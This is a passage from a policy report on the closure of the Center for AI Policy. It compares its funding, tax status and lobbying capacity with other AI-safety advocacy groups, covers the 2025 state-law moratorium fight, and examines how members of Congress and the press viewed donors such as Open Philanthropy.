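The AI Policy Network's lobbying filings mention extreme risks from "uncontrolled superintelligence", according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Its website also warned of what might happen if an adversary reached human-level AI before the United States did. Dickens worried that the second warning would encourage an arms race, although he doubted that the network intended it.

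The Long-Term Future Fund manager who spoke to Green-Lowe in April 2025 worried that CAIP was no longer clear enough about extinction. Some of these groups may have lost donors by being blunt, but nothing in CAIP's correspondence shows that CAIP did.

### Depending on one donor

Several of the surviving groups relied more heavily on a single funder than CAIP seems to have. Open Philanthropy's fund supplied 57% of ARI's income in 2024. SFF's 2024 award was worth 45% of the Action Fund's income that year. Colbourn gave 90% of what PauseAI US raised in its emergency appeal. No funder provided half of CAIP's revenue, according to Impala. Impala made errors about ARI's donors, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Green-Lowe's account that several private donors each wrote six-figure cheques.

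So a high share of funding from one donor does not predict which group closed. One gift from Buterin made the Future of Life Institute rich, and he cannot take the money back. CAIP's former research fellow saw little sign that the institute had actively raised money since, and it now gives grants to other groups. No donor can threaten its budget by losing interest, so it is more independent than any group that has to renew its grants each year, even though on paper it looks like an extreme case of donor concentration.

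The groups differ in how much of the next year's spending depends on new funding decisions. The Future of Life Institute depends on them for very little, and ARI's dependence in 2025 was probably modest. CAIP needed them for all its spending after May, and its donors seem to have lost confidence at around the same time.

Donors can also run short at the same time for reasons unrelated to the groups they support. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, asked what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that both Tallinn and Moskovitz had a lot of their wealth tied up in AI. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. A group that gets half its money from each man could lose funding from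 both in a crash, even though it looks diversified.

The law caps how much any one person may give to a political action committee. Someone at ARI told Dickens that its committee therefore depends on many small donors, however well funded the rest of ARI is.

### A large early gift

The Future of Life Institute is the best example of an early gift protecting a group, but the timing at other groups fits that theory poorly. CAIP raised more in its first year than ARI did, and nearly as much as the Action Fund. Its disadvantage appeared in the second year, when the other two took in several million dollars and CAIP still had to build its budget from smaller gifts.

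PauseAI US doesn't fit the revised version either, because it survived without ever having a gift on that scale. It got by with three staff, low salaries and volunteers. A group that wants to keep ten professionals in Washington may need either a large grant or a wide base of smaller donors, and CAIP had neither.

Grantmakers may have given ARI and the Action Fund large sums because they already thought these groups were likely to succeed. The money would then be partly a sign of the groups' strength and only partly its cause. If Open Philanthropy's doubts about CAIP's political skill were justified, a $3 million grant in 2024 would have kept CAIP open until 2026 without making it better at lobbying.

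### A charity alongside the lobby

ARI, the Action Fund and the AI Policy Network each had a linked charity, and the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US were charities themselves. CAIP's companion charity was still waiting for a decision from the IRS. None of the funders mentioned this difference as a reason for choosing other groups over CAIP.

The AI Policy Network, for example, has a sister charity, the AI Policy Institute, which planned a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. About 55% was for core staff, 25% for polling, research and events, and 20% for legal work, offices and travel. Donors can deduct gifts that fund any of this, and SFF awarded the institute $1,635,000 in 2025, equal to 42% of the planned budget. The network itself needs money mainly for lobbying legislators. It has reported $130,000 across four filings for an outside lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol, which is less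 than the average cost of one CAIP employee for a year.

CAIP had to cover its research, briefings, rent and bookkeeping with money that donors could not deduct. It could hardly raise money from donors like Dickens, who held most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund that he could not use for political groups. He therefore made separate lists of charities and 501(c)(4)s. By November 2025 he had chosen PauseAI US from the charities but was still undecided about the 501(c)(4)s.

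This explanation has a clear mechanism but also exceptions. Encode and ControlAI are on Dickens's list of groups to which gifts are not deductible, and neither closed. CAIP also raised plenty of money in 2024 without a charity, so its tax status can't by itself explain the sudden fall in funding in 2025, though it would have made the fall harder to recover from.

### Eight groups and one closure

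If none of these explanations were true and one of the eight groups in the first table had closed through bad luck alone, there would still be a 63% chance that it was one of the five that spoke openly about extinction. Its closure would then seem to support the bluntness theory even though bluntness had nothing to do with it.

Testing several theories makes false matches more likely. If each of three unrelated traits belonged to half the groups, a group picked at random would have a seven in eight chance of having at least one. A trait that only CAIP had would match by chance just one time in eight, but such traits are easy to find once the outcome is known. CAIP was the only one of the eight known to be waiting for approval of a companion charity. It was also the only one known to have had ten staff and five weeks of cash, which is nearly the same as going broke.

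The table is also limited by how its groups were selected. Dickens's 2025 review of the field, commissioned by Rethink Priorities, identified 77 organisations. The eight here are the ones that people discussing CAIP tended to name, and people tend to name groups that succeeded or failed publicly. Two volunteers who wanted to lobby Congress, failed to get a first grant and went back to their jobs would not appear. If outspoken groups usually failed at that stage, the table would make bluntness look safer than it is.

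Luck also affects individual grants. Zvi wrote that SFF's assessors had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb. Encode might have had a much worse 2025 if three different people had sat on the panel that favoured it, and this comparison would then include two struggling groups.

A better test would start with every group that applied for money to lobby on AI risk in a given year, such as 2023. Someone who did not know what became of the groups would rate how openly each talked about extinction, how much of its income it had to renew every year and whether it had a linked charity. SFF and the other grantmakers have most of the records this needs, but they publish the grants they make and not the applications they turn down.

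## Records of work in Congress: what lapsed and what continued

In just under two years, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 406 meetings with congressional offices and put on 20 events, by Green-Lowe's count. Some of that work ended when CAIP closed, but other groups were already doing the rest or took it up within a year. Whether each kind of work continued depended largely on what it took to run.

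| Channel | CAIP's record | What it takes | Can a charity do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with aides | 406 meetings | Lobbyists, and experts to answer questions | Yes, within limits once it asks for support on a bill |
| Briefings and exhibitions | Eight briefings, one exhibition | A room, speakers and someone to write a report | Yes |
| Drafting and editing bills | One model bill, edits to three others | A lawyer and a technical expert | Within limits |
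| Endorsing bills | About a dozen | Time to read each bill | Within limits |
| Proposals for defence and spending bills | Fifteen | Months of follow-up | Within limits |
| Visits by constituents | A network of 25 colleges | An organiser and months of recruiting | Within limits, but unpaid time doesn't count |

CAIP budgeted about $48,000 a year for events and had averaged roughly ten a year, so each cost around $5,000 plus staff time. According to CAIP's former research fellow, the eight briefings reached more than 150 congressional staff, or about 19 each. They covered subjects aides already worked on, such as music, education and cybersecurity, and CAIP used them mainly to meet people who had never heard of the organization. Kraus noted in the final newsletter that one of the last briefings, on AI agents, took place in the Rayburn House Office Building.

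CAIP had held an exhibition in the same building on 24 February 2025, featuring student teams from 14 universities. According to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, visitors tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster stayed for half an hour.

### Three edited bills that did not pass

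A count of meetings is weak evidence of influence. Green-Lowe conceded that offices will often give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two with a junior aide, because that is easier than refusing. He put more weight on repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also asked CAIP for advice, but he did not say how many of the 406 meetings were like this.

Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. These were the kind of edits that would give a safety office more power, keep its officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the Congress of 2023 and 2024, which passed unusually few laws of any kind. He would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts or ask the offices whether they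 would have made the changes anyway.

The endorsements are easier to check. Three sponsors quoted CAIP in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to its support for several bills. CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to identify their customers. The former research fellow pointed to research in which bills with more endorsements attracted more co-sponsors. But none of the eight endorsed bills Kraus listed had passed by the time CAIP closed.

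CAIP endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, after he pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe recognised some of the letter's language from CAIP's candidate survey. Someone in Kean's office had probably read the survey, but the letter did not require the companies to do anything.

Green-Lowe thought Congress would eventually act on AI, after a mass movement or a disaster, just as it had passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. In his view, one such opportunity had already come in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had neither a bill nor lobbyists. CAIP was supposed to be ready for the next one. Under that plan, most of the benefit comes at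 the end, so a group that closes after two years loses much of what its donors have paid for.

### What two lobbyists can cover

By Green-Lowe's account, most of the aides who handled AI policy in either chamber met CAIP for half an hour roughly every three months. Congress has 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, which makes 785 possible stops for CAIP's two lobbyists. Assuming 60 working days in a quarter, the daily load looks like this:

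| Offices to visit once a quarter | Meetings a day for each of two lobbyists | Meetings a day for one lobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| 785 (every member and committee) | 6.5 | 13 |
| 535 (every member) | 4.5 | 9 |
| 100 (a priority list) | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 (CAIP's average pace) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Thirteen half-hour meetings would take six and a half hours, not counting walking or email. CAIP met far less often, holding 406 meetings over about eight quarters, or roughly 50 a quarter. Even if all of them had fallen in its last year, that would be about 100 a quarter, or 13% of the possible stops. Green-Lowe's "most" can therefore be right only if he had fewer than 200 people in mind, presumably aides to the most important members and committees.

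Meetings are a small part of an advocate's job. When ControlAI advertised for an advocate in Washington, it described a typical day of emailing dozens of staffers in the morning, supporting a colleague's briefing over lunch, meeting congressional offices in the afternoon and revising the briefing materials in the evening.

Aides are short of time too. Green-Lowe estimated that an aide who works 3,000 hours a year has about an hour for any single AI proposal, and perhaps 20 or 30 minutes of real attention after interruptions. If CAIP did get four half-hour meetings a year with an office, those two hours were at least four times the attention he thought a proposal would normally get.

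Suppose a ten-person team has two lobbyists who each see 50 offices a quarter, and it shrinks to five people, only one of them a lobbyist. That lobbyist has to take over some of the work of finding constituents, checking technical claims and calling trade associations. If this takes half the lobbyist's time, halving the team cuts the number of offices it sees each quarter by three-quarters, from 100 to 25. The lobbyist could still see all 100 by visiting each once a year, but a bill could be written and amended and then fail between visits.

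The lobbyist could instead focus on one committee. Visiting 30 members' offices every month takes about one and a half meetings a day, which is manageable. But CAIP would then have had to stop lobbying most of Congress, and the law it wanted needed majorities in both chambers. Constituent visits are also hard to scale down, because nobody comes without an organiser.

Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, lists Brian Waldrip, Kate Forscey and Green-Lowe as lobbyists for CAIP. The group reported spending $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. It could afford to pay its staff for only two months of that quarter, which cost about $267,000, so lobbying made up roughly 28% of its spending. Much of the rest presumably paid for the colleagues the lobbyists relied on.

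CAIP was also tiny compared with the rest of the AI lobby. *Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI issues in 2025. Many probably spent only part of their time on AI, and not all opposed regulation.

### What happened to each channel

CAIP had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington for a day of action in autumn 2025. Its college network had grown from 14 groups to 25, and it was recruiting through national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. There is no public record that the event took place. Planning it would have required an organiser all summer, and by June CAIP could not pay anyone. The student groups could continue working in their own towns, but they had lost the people who booked their meetings on Capitol Hill.

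Other groups were organising constituents separately. By September 2025 PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups, which had helped it get over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers, according to CAIP's former fellow. ControlAI has set up local chapters and reports helping people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. If each person wrote to two senators and a representative, about 65,000 people took part. That is far more than CAIP could have brought to Washington, although congressional aides know that sending a ready-made message takes much less effort than visiting.

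The fifteen proposals are the hardest to trace. Several offices had invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, and for the spending bills. CAIP did not publish its proposals, so outsiders can't check whether any got into the bills. The defence bill was still open in December, more than six months after CAIP closed. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) described lobbyists across industries trying to attach provisions to it that month. An aide who liked one of CAIP's ideas could have kept pushing it, but would have had to answer objections without CAIP's help.

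The bills that CAIP endorsed did better, because the AI Policy Network was already lobbying and worked on several of the same ones. The network's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which its chief operating officer signed in July, names seven lobbyists, two of them former congressmen. Four of the eight bills on Kraus's list appear in it:

- the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who report dangers at AI companies;
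- the VET AI Act, on standards for outside assessments of AI systems;
- the CREATE AI Act, on wider access to computing power;
- the Chip Security Act, on checking where exported AI chips end up.

The same filing covers both chambers' defence bills and the 2027 spending bills. In the spending bills, the network sought money for research on controlling AI and a permanent legal basis for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The disclosure form doesn't show how hard anyone lobbied, but it does show that the network continued to lobby on these bills. CAIP had planned to lobby for the whistleblower bill as soon as a sponsor introduced it.

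According to Starr, in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, the network held more than two dozen private events in a year, usually dinners, at which members of Congress discussed AI for one to three hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) At two hours each, that comes to about 50 hours, mostly with the members themselves, while CAIP's 406 meetings came to about 200 hours over two years, mainly with aides. Even when a dinner persuades a member, an aide still has to read the bill. The network needed outside lobbying firms as well as its own staff, and expected to spend about a fifth of the money it raised for lobbying on those firms.

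ControlAI started briefing Congress in mid-2025, just as CAIP was closing. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026. That is around 30 new offices a quarter, a respectable pace compared with CAIP's 50 meetings, many of which were repeat visits. Regular meetings with congressional staff therefore continued after CAIP closed, but its relationships did not transfer, and ControlAI had to introduce itself to offices that had spent two years getting to know CAIP.

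### The moratorium fight

In May, a government-relations professional commenting on Green-Lowe's appeal thought the federal government would very likely try to override state AI laws within a year, and called this a bad time to lose CAIP's team. By June, the Senate was considering Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

CAIP does not appear in The Texas Tribune's account of the groups fighting the AI law moratorium. The newspaper quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who objected that the measure would put innovation ahead of everything else. ARI did much of the organising, by its own account. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI had helped to assemble a coalition of over 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and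 to collect 25,000 petitions from voters. It also held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers a few days before the vote, so its campaign needed organisers and press staff as much as lobbyists.

The contest over the moratorium was closer than the final 99 to 1 vote against it. Republicans held 53 seats, and four of them, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, openly opposed the measure. With all 47 Democrats, they would have had 51 votes to remove it. Blackburn then agreed to a weaker version with Cruz, which left 50 votes for removal, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice-president votes for it.

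Opponents had little time to change Blackburn's mind. They argued that Tennessee, her state, would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole in the compromise, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn withdrew from the deal. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, nearly everyone voted against it, including Cruz.

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk were a small part of the opposition to the moratorium. Governors, attorneys general, unions and religious organisations also opposed it. A consumer advocate who spoke to CalMatters (2025) named the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents. These other opponents talked about children's safety, artists' rights and the risk that states would lose access to $42 billion of broadband money, not about extinction. The Alliance for Secure AI came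 closest to raising extinction, with advertisements reminding conservative viewers that politicians on their own side, including Cruz, had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue".

CAIP's absence can't have mattered much to the result. Its two lobbyists might have visited a few undecided offices, and its name would have been one more on a list of over 130. ARI's presence probably did matter, because somebody had to hold that coalition together. The win was also defensive, leaving states free to regulate AI but putting no federal limit on any company.

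By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering a new attempt to preempt state AI laws, possibly through the defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, by the Center for American Progress. The final defence bill did not include preemption. The groups that had fought in June had to do so again five months later, and only those that still had staff were able to.

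### What donors would pay for

There is fairly good evidence that donors pushed the field away from asking for binding limits and towards education and research, but weaker evidence that they pushed it towards talk of national security. In its email to CAIP, Open Philanthropy most valued the work that an ordinary charity could have done, and the grant records show a similar preference. Green-Lowe compiled a list of eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into a usable document. Under one from 2020, AI companies would promise to share most of any enormous future profits. Five years later, he wrote, no one had drafted the clause a company would need to adopt.

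The AI Policy Network's income is split in the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for polling and research through the network's sister charity. According to Starr, the network had received $629,000 for lobbying in a year and pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals. Those individuals were paying for a group that talks directly to members of Congress about losing control of AI, so blunt language did not put them off. The tax rules explain this split at least as well as any distaste for lobbying.

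CAIP's choice of policy depended more on Congress than on donors. When its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, Green-Lowe reported "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but proposing mandatory security audits got them invited back. In April 2025 they rewrote their model bill to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditors and less bureaucracy. CAIP also softened its language for its audience. In its press release for the exhibition, it hoped for laws against "unreliable AI", the sort of wording that a manager at one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, complained about two months later.

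ControlAI's experience makes the blank stares harder to interpret. It has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff, even though it asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and won't support policies that don't address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. CAIP may have given up on the subject too early, or offices may have become more willing to listen as AI improved. However, ControlAI counts briefings, and an aide may attend one without wanting another.

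Some of the money in 2026 went to elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million from donors to super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on campaigns. That sum would have covered CAIP's budget for more than three years. The donors are anonymous, so they may or may not have once declined to pay for lobbying. But at least some AI safety donors were willing to fund politics, and with more money than CAIP ever asked for.

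### Who else was writing strong bills?

CAIP's former research fellow wrote in September 2025 that, as far as the fellow knew, no advocacy organisation was still developing legislation that could substantially reduce the risk. CAIP's own model bill, the Responsible AI Act, sets the standard for comparison. Green-Lowe described its main parts:

- private audits of the most advanced AI models, and a small federal office that could block a release if the audit did not satisfy it;
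- security standards for the largest data centres, which would also have to know who their customers were;
- reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter;
- a right for groups of people to sue over an AI disaster that cost them $1 billion or more;
- emergency powers to act against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

Drafting a full bill requires settling questions that a list of principles can leave open. Congressional offices kept asking CAIP which department would run the new office it proposed. CAIP's staff talked to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, and learned that it was not a regulator and did not want to become one. They decided that the Commerce Department needed a new office. Senator Mitt Romney's December 2024 bill proposed the same solution.

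Romney's bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, shows that legislators were drafting binding rules too. It would have put frontier models under federal oversight to prevent cyberattacks and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe thought it too narrow because it did nothing about AI that pursues goals of its own. He also noted in May 2025 that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had never turned their one-page framework of 2023 into a bill. They introduced one, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, in the same month as the fellow's complaint. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* includes this bill.

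Someone in Washington was therefore writing strong federal legislation, but the fellow's claim was about advocacy groups, and it holds up better for them. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee that September for independent audits of high-risk AI and for safety tests before companies release AI companions. It argued from consumer protection and listed what it wanted but did not supply a bill. Starr gave data-centre security and transparency as examples of what the AI Policy Network lobbied for. Both are more modest than an office that can stop a release. ControlAI wants something stronger than CAIP did, but describes its American work as briefing legislators and mobilising voters.

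More drafts appeared in 2026. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed prepared a bill to require human oversight and a manual override for the Pentagon's AI weapons until they proved reliable enough, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The bill's requirements were binding but covered only the military. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that in September OpenAI described lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements as part of its strategy. A company that asks for rules has reason to prefer ones it can already meet. Aides who wanted a second opinion on such rules could still read CAIP's bill, but CAIP no longer had staff to explain it.

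## How members of Congress judged the groups' independence

Before recommending a group's bill, a congressional aide may want to know who funds the group and whether the donor influenced the text. Bank records and correspondence could show both, but it is harder to find out what legislators believe, and they may miss a donor's influence or imagine it. In 2024 Politico reported that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and another new lobby received money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy. A year later Open Philanthropy refused CAIP a grant, and CAIP closed. An aide who remembered the article could still have thought CAIP spoke for Open Philanthropy after the refusal.

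Journalists and campaigners have written a great deal about the donors, but members of Congress have said less on record, mostly in letters, interviews and press office statements. The members objected far more clearly to foreign ties, federal grants and thin evidence than to private American donors.

### What members put in writing

| Date | Who wrote | About whom | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
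| December 2023 | House Science Committee members of both parties | A federal agency and the AI safety researchers it might fund | Secrecy, and no open competition for grants |
| November 2024 | Senator Ted Cruz | Centre for the Governance of AI | Foreign influence without registration |
| 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | Future of Privacy Forum | Federal grants spent on promoting AI laws |
| July 2026 | Representative Lance Gooden's office | Foreign-linked groups in AI advocacy | Undisclosed foreign money |

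In the 2024 letter, Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations working on US AI policy had ignored the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to register with the Justice Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* gives his main example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. GovAI staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and the group was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

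As Cruz quoted FARA, an organisation may have to register if a foreign principal "financed, or subsidized" most of its activities, even if nobody abroad gave it orders. But the organisation's political work must also be "for or in the interests of" that principal. Cruz's evidence mainly concerned where GovAI was based and who ran it. He wrote that its American branch had only a "virtual office", that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens and that its director lived in Britain. The committee's release does not list any of GovAI's donors.

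Cruz gave the Justice Department until 12 December to hand over any registration papers and its correspondence with GovAI, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, but did not say whether it should have registered. Cruz's letter objected above all to European-style regulation, and the Reuters account in Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* accordingly gives more space to European governments than to GovAI.

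By the time of his second inquiry, Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. He questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* accuses the forum of using federal money to promote left-wing AI laws in the states, including an early Texas bill that required testing before anyone could use an AI system. Cruz complained that a group calling itself a "neutral facilitator" had political aims.

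Neither of Cruz's targets was a Washington lobby concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. Still, the two cases show that a powerful senator would investigate an AI nonprofit's independence, so groups that feared his attention had some reason to. They provide little evidence about whether he objected to American donors. Cruz also opposed both organisations' goals, and he might never have questioned the independence of a group he agreed with.

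The 2023 House letter came closer to criticising AI safety research as a field. Members of both parties told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that it had been too secretive about planned research grants and had not announced a competition for them. They also warned that outside groups working on AI safety routinely "hide behind secrecy". Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND, a large think tank. The article described RAND as tied to tech billionaires and the effective altruism movement, but the objections it attributed to the members were about procedure and the quality of the research.

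Foreign money came up again in a letter to the Justice Department dated 21 July 2026, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). The letter was a request to investigate any foreign-linked advocacy groups or nonprofits that were breaking disclosure laws. One specific concern was whether AI advocates properly disclosed funding connected to "adversarial governments". That concern does not apply to Dustin Moskovitz, who is American, or Jaan Tallinn, who comes from Estonia, a US ally. The broader request might still cover a group that got most of its money from Tallinn.

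### Offices that accepted donor-funded staff

Politico put the question of donor influence directly to several offices in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute's fellows, who worked in Congress while outside money paid their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The offices gave these answers:

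| Office | Reply |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | The senator makes his own decisions; no comment on whether the fellow was helping with his AI licensing plan |
| Senator Todd Young | The fellow works on biosecurity and has little to do with AI policy |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under the committee's policy staff, on its priorities |
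| Senate Commerce Committee | Fellowships have long been useful, and the committee has since hired its fellow full-time |
| Senator Mike Rounds | None |

Most of these replies are about who gives the fellow instructions. None of the offices seemed to think that a donor's money alone compromised a fellow's independence. But they were defending arrangements they had chosen, and they were unlikely to tell a reporter that a billionaire was influencing their policy. The Commerce Committee's decision to hire its fellow is better evidence than any of the statements, because the committee would now pay the salary itself.

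The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow, paid for by Open Philanthropy, on its staff two months before its members complained about secretive AI safety researchers. The committee was evidently willing both to accept this help and to criticise the field.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more critical, telling Politico that there should be "full disclosure" of where fellows came from. He compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly separate foundation. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global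 catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity".

A congressional office can't supervise a lobbyist's work as it can a fellow's, but it can ignore that work, and it normally knows that the lobbyist wants something. Skaggs's concern about disclosure therefore applies less to a registered lobby like CAIP, although CAIP's donors could be just as hard to identify.

Senator Mitt Romney took a RAND witness seriously despite RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That September, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He later introduced the frontier AI bill that CAIP considered too narrow. Romney may not have known about the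 grants, so his response does not show that he had considered them and dismissed them.

### Legislators who doubted the danger

The members who became more sceptical in 2024 gave reasons unrelated to donors. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later he told Politico that fear alone did not justify a law and he wanted to know exactly which harm it would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path" and said the likely harms did not include "an army of evil robots". Both interviews appeared in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

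Politico had already published its stories about billionaire donors, so Lieu and Obernolte could easily have complained about the donors, but the remarks it quoted were about the strength of the evidence. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, though neither man had an obvious motive to hide a dislike of Open Philanthropy.

Obernolte had also spent months talking to IBM and its allies, which opposed strict rules, and their financial interest had not deterred him. A commenter on the article complained that its author treated company lobbying as normal and philanthropic lobbying as strange and possibly sinister. If legislators do the same, nonprofits could face more questions about their donors than companies face about their profits. Another possible explanation for the companies' success, based on Obernolte's remarks, is that they persuaded him on the substance.

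By September 2026, some Republicans were dismissing apocalyptic predictions about AI as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). The article found that they distrusted the largest AI companies more than the technology. This suspicion should fall less on a nonprofit with nothing to sell, unless legislators think it is working for one of the companies.

### What the press said about donors

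Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon began a series in late 2023 about Open Philanthropy and the groups around it, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*. In his 2024 article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, he reported that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Critics told him the groups were distracting Congress from job losses and discrimination and that their proposals would make it harder for small companies to compete.

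The second criticism concerns licensing, which CAIP supported. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, which would therefore entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had links to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on the company's board. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones.

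The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". CAIP asked for licensing even though Clark had publicly opposed it and Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy. This makes it harder to argue that CAIP spoke for Anthropic, though the law might still have helped the company.

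Later coverage focused on party politics. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examined Encode and the Secure AI Project, which were lobbying for safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It reported that philanthropies linked to Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder and liberal donor, had been Encode's main funders in 2023, and that several of its staff had worked for Democrats or left-leaning organisations. Nick Beckstead, who led the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public wanted safeguards.

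The newspaper pointed out that lawmakers introduced bills soon after the groups hired lobbyists. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to a Republican state representative's campaign days before he introduced one. The groups may have prompted the bills, but they may also have hired lobbyists because they knew the bills were coming. Republicans sponsored the bills in all three states. They may not have known who paid the groups, but the groups' links to the left evidently did not deter them. These sponsors were state legislators, however, and members of Congress face more pressure from the White House.

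The articles contain less evidence than their number suggests. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated a quotation that Politico had published in 2023, in which a government watchdog accused AI interests of "inserting its staffers into Congress". An aide who searched for Horizon would find the accusation twice and might think two investigations had reached it separately.

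In May 2025 Green-Lowe claimed that CAIP had made the coverage more favourable. He wrote that reporters had lost their "unhealthy interest" in the movement's funding and were now portraying its members as heroes. By then CAIP had appeared in 46 news items, but he did not say how many were favourable or compare them with earlier coverage. CAIP's former research fellow came to doubt that CAIP had caused the change.

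Any improvement was temporary. In September 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), a Fox News article, reported on critics who saw a coordinated campaign of AI doom behind Moskovitz's giving. Two days later, Crozier (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Neither article shows how a member of Congress reacted, but both gave arguments to anyone who wanted to dismiss the groups.

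### Attacks from the White House and industry campaigns

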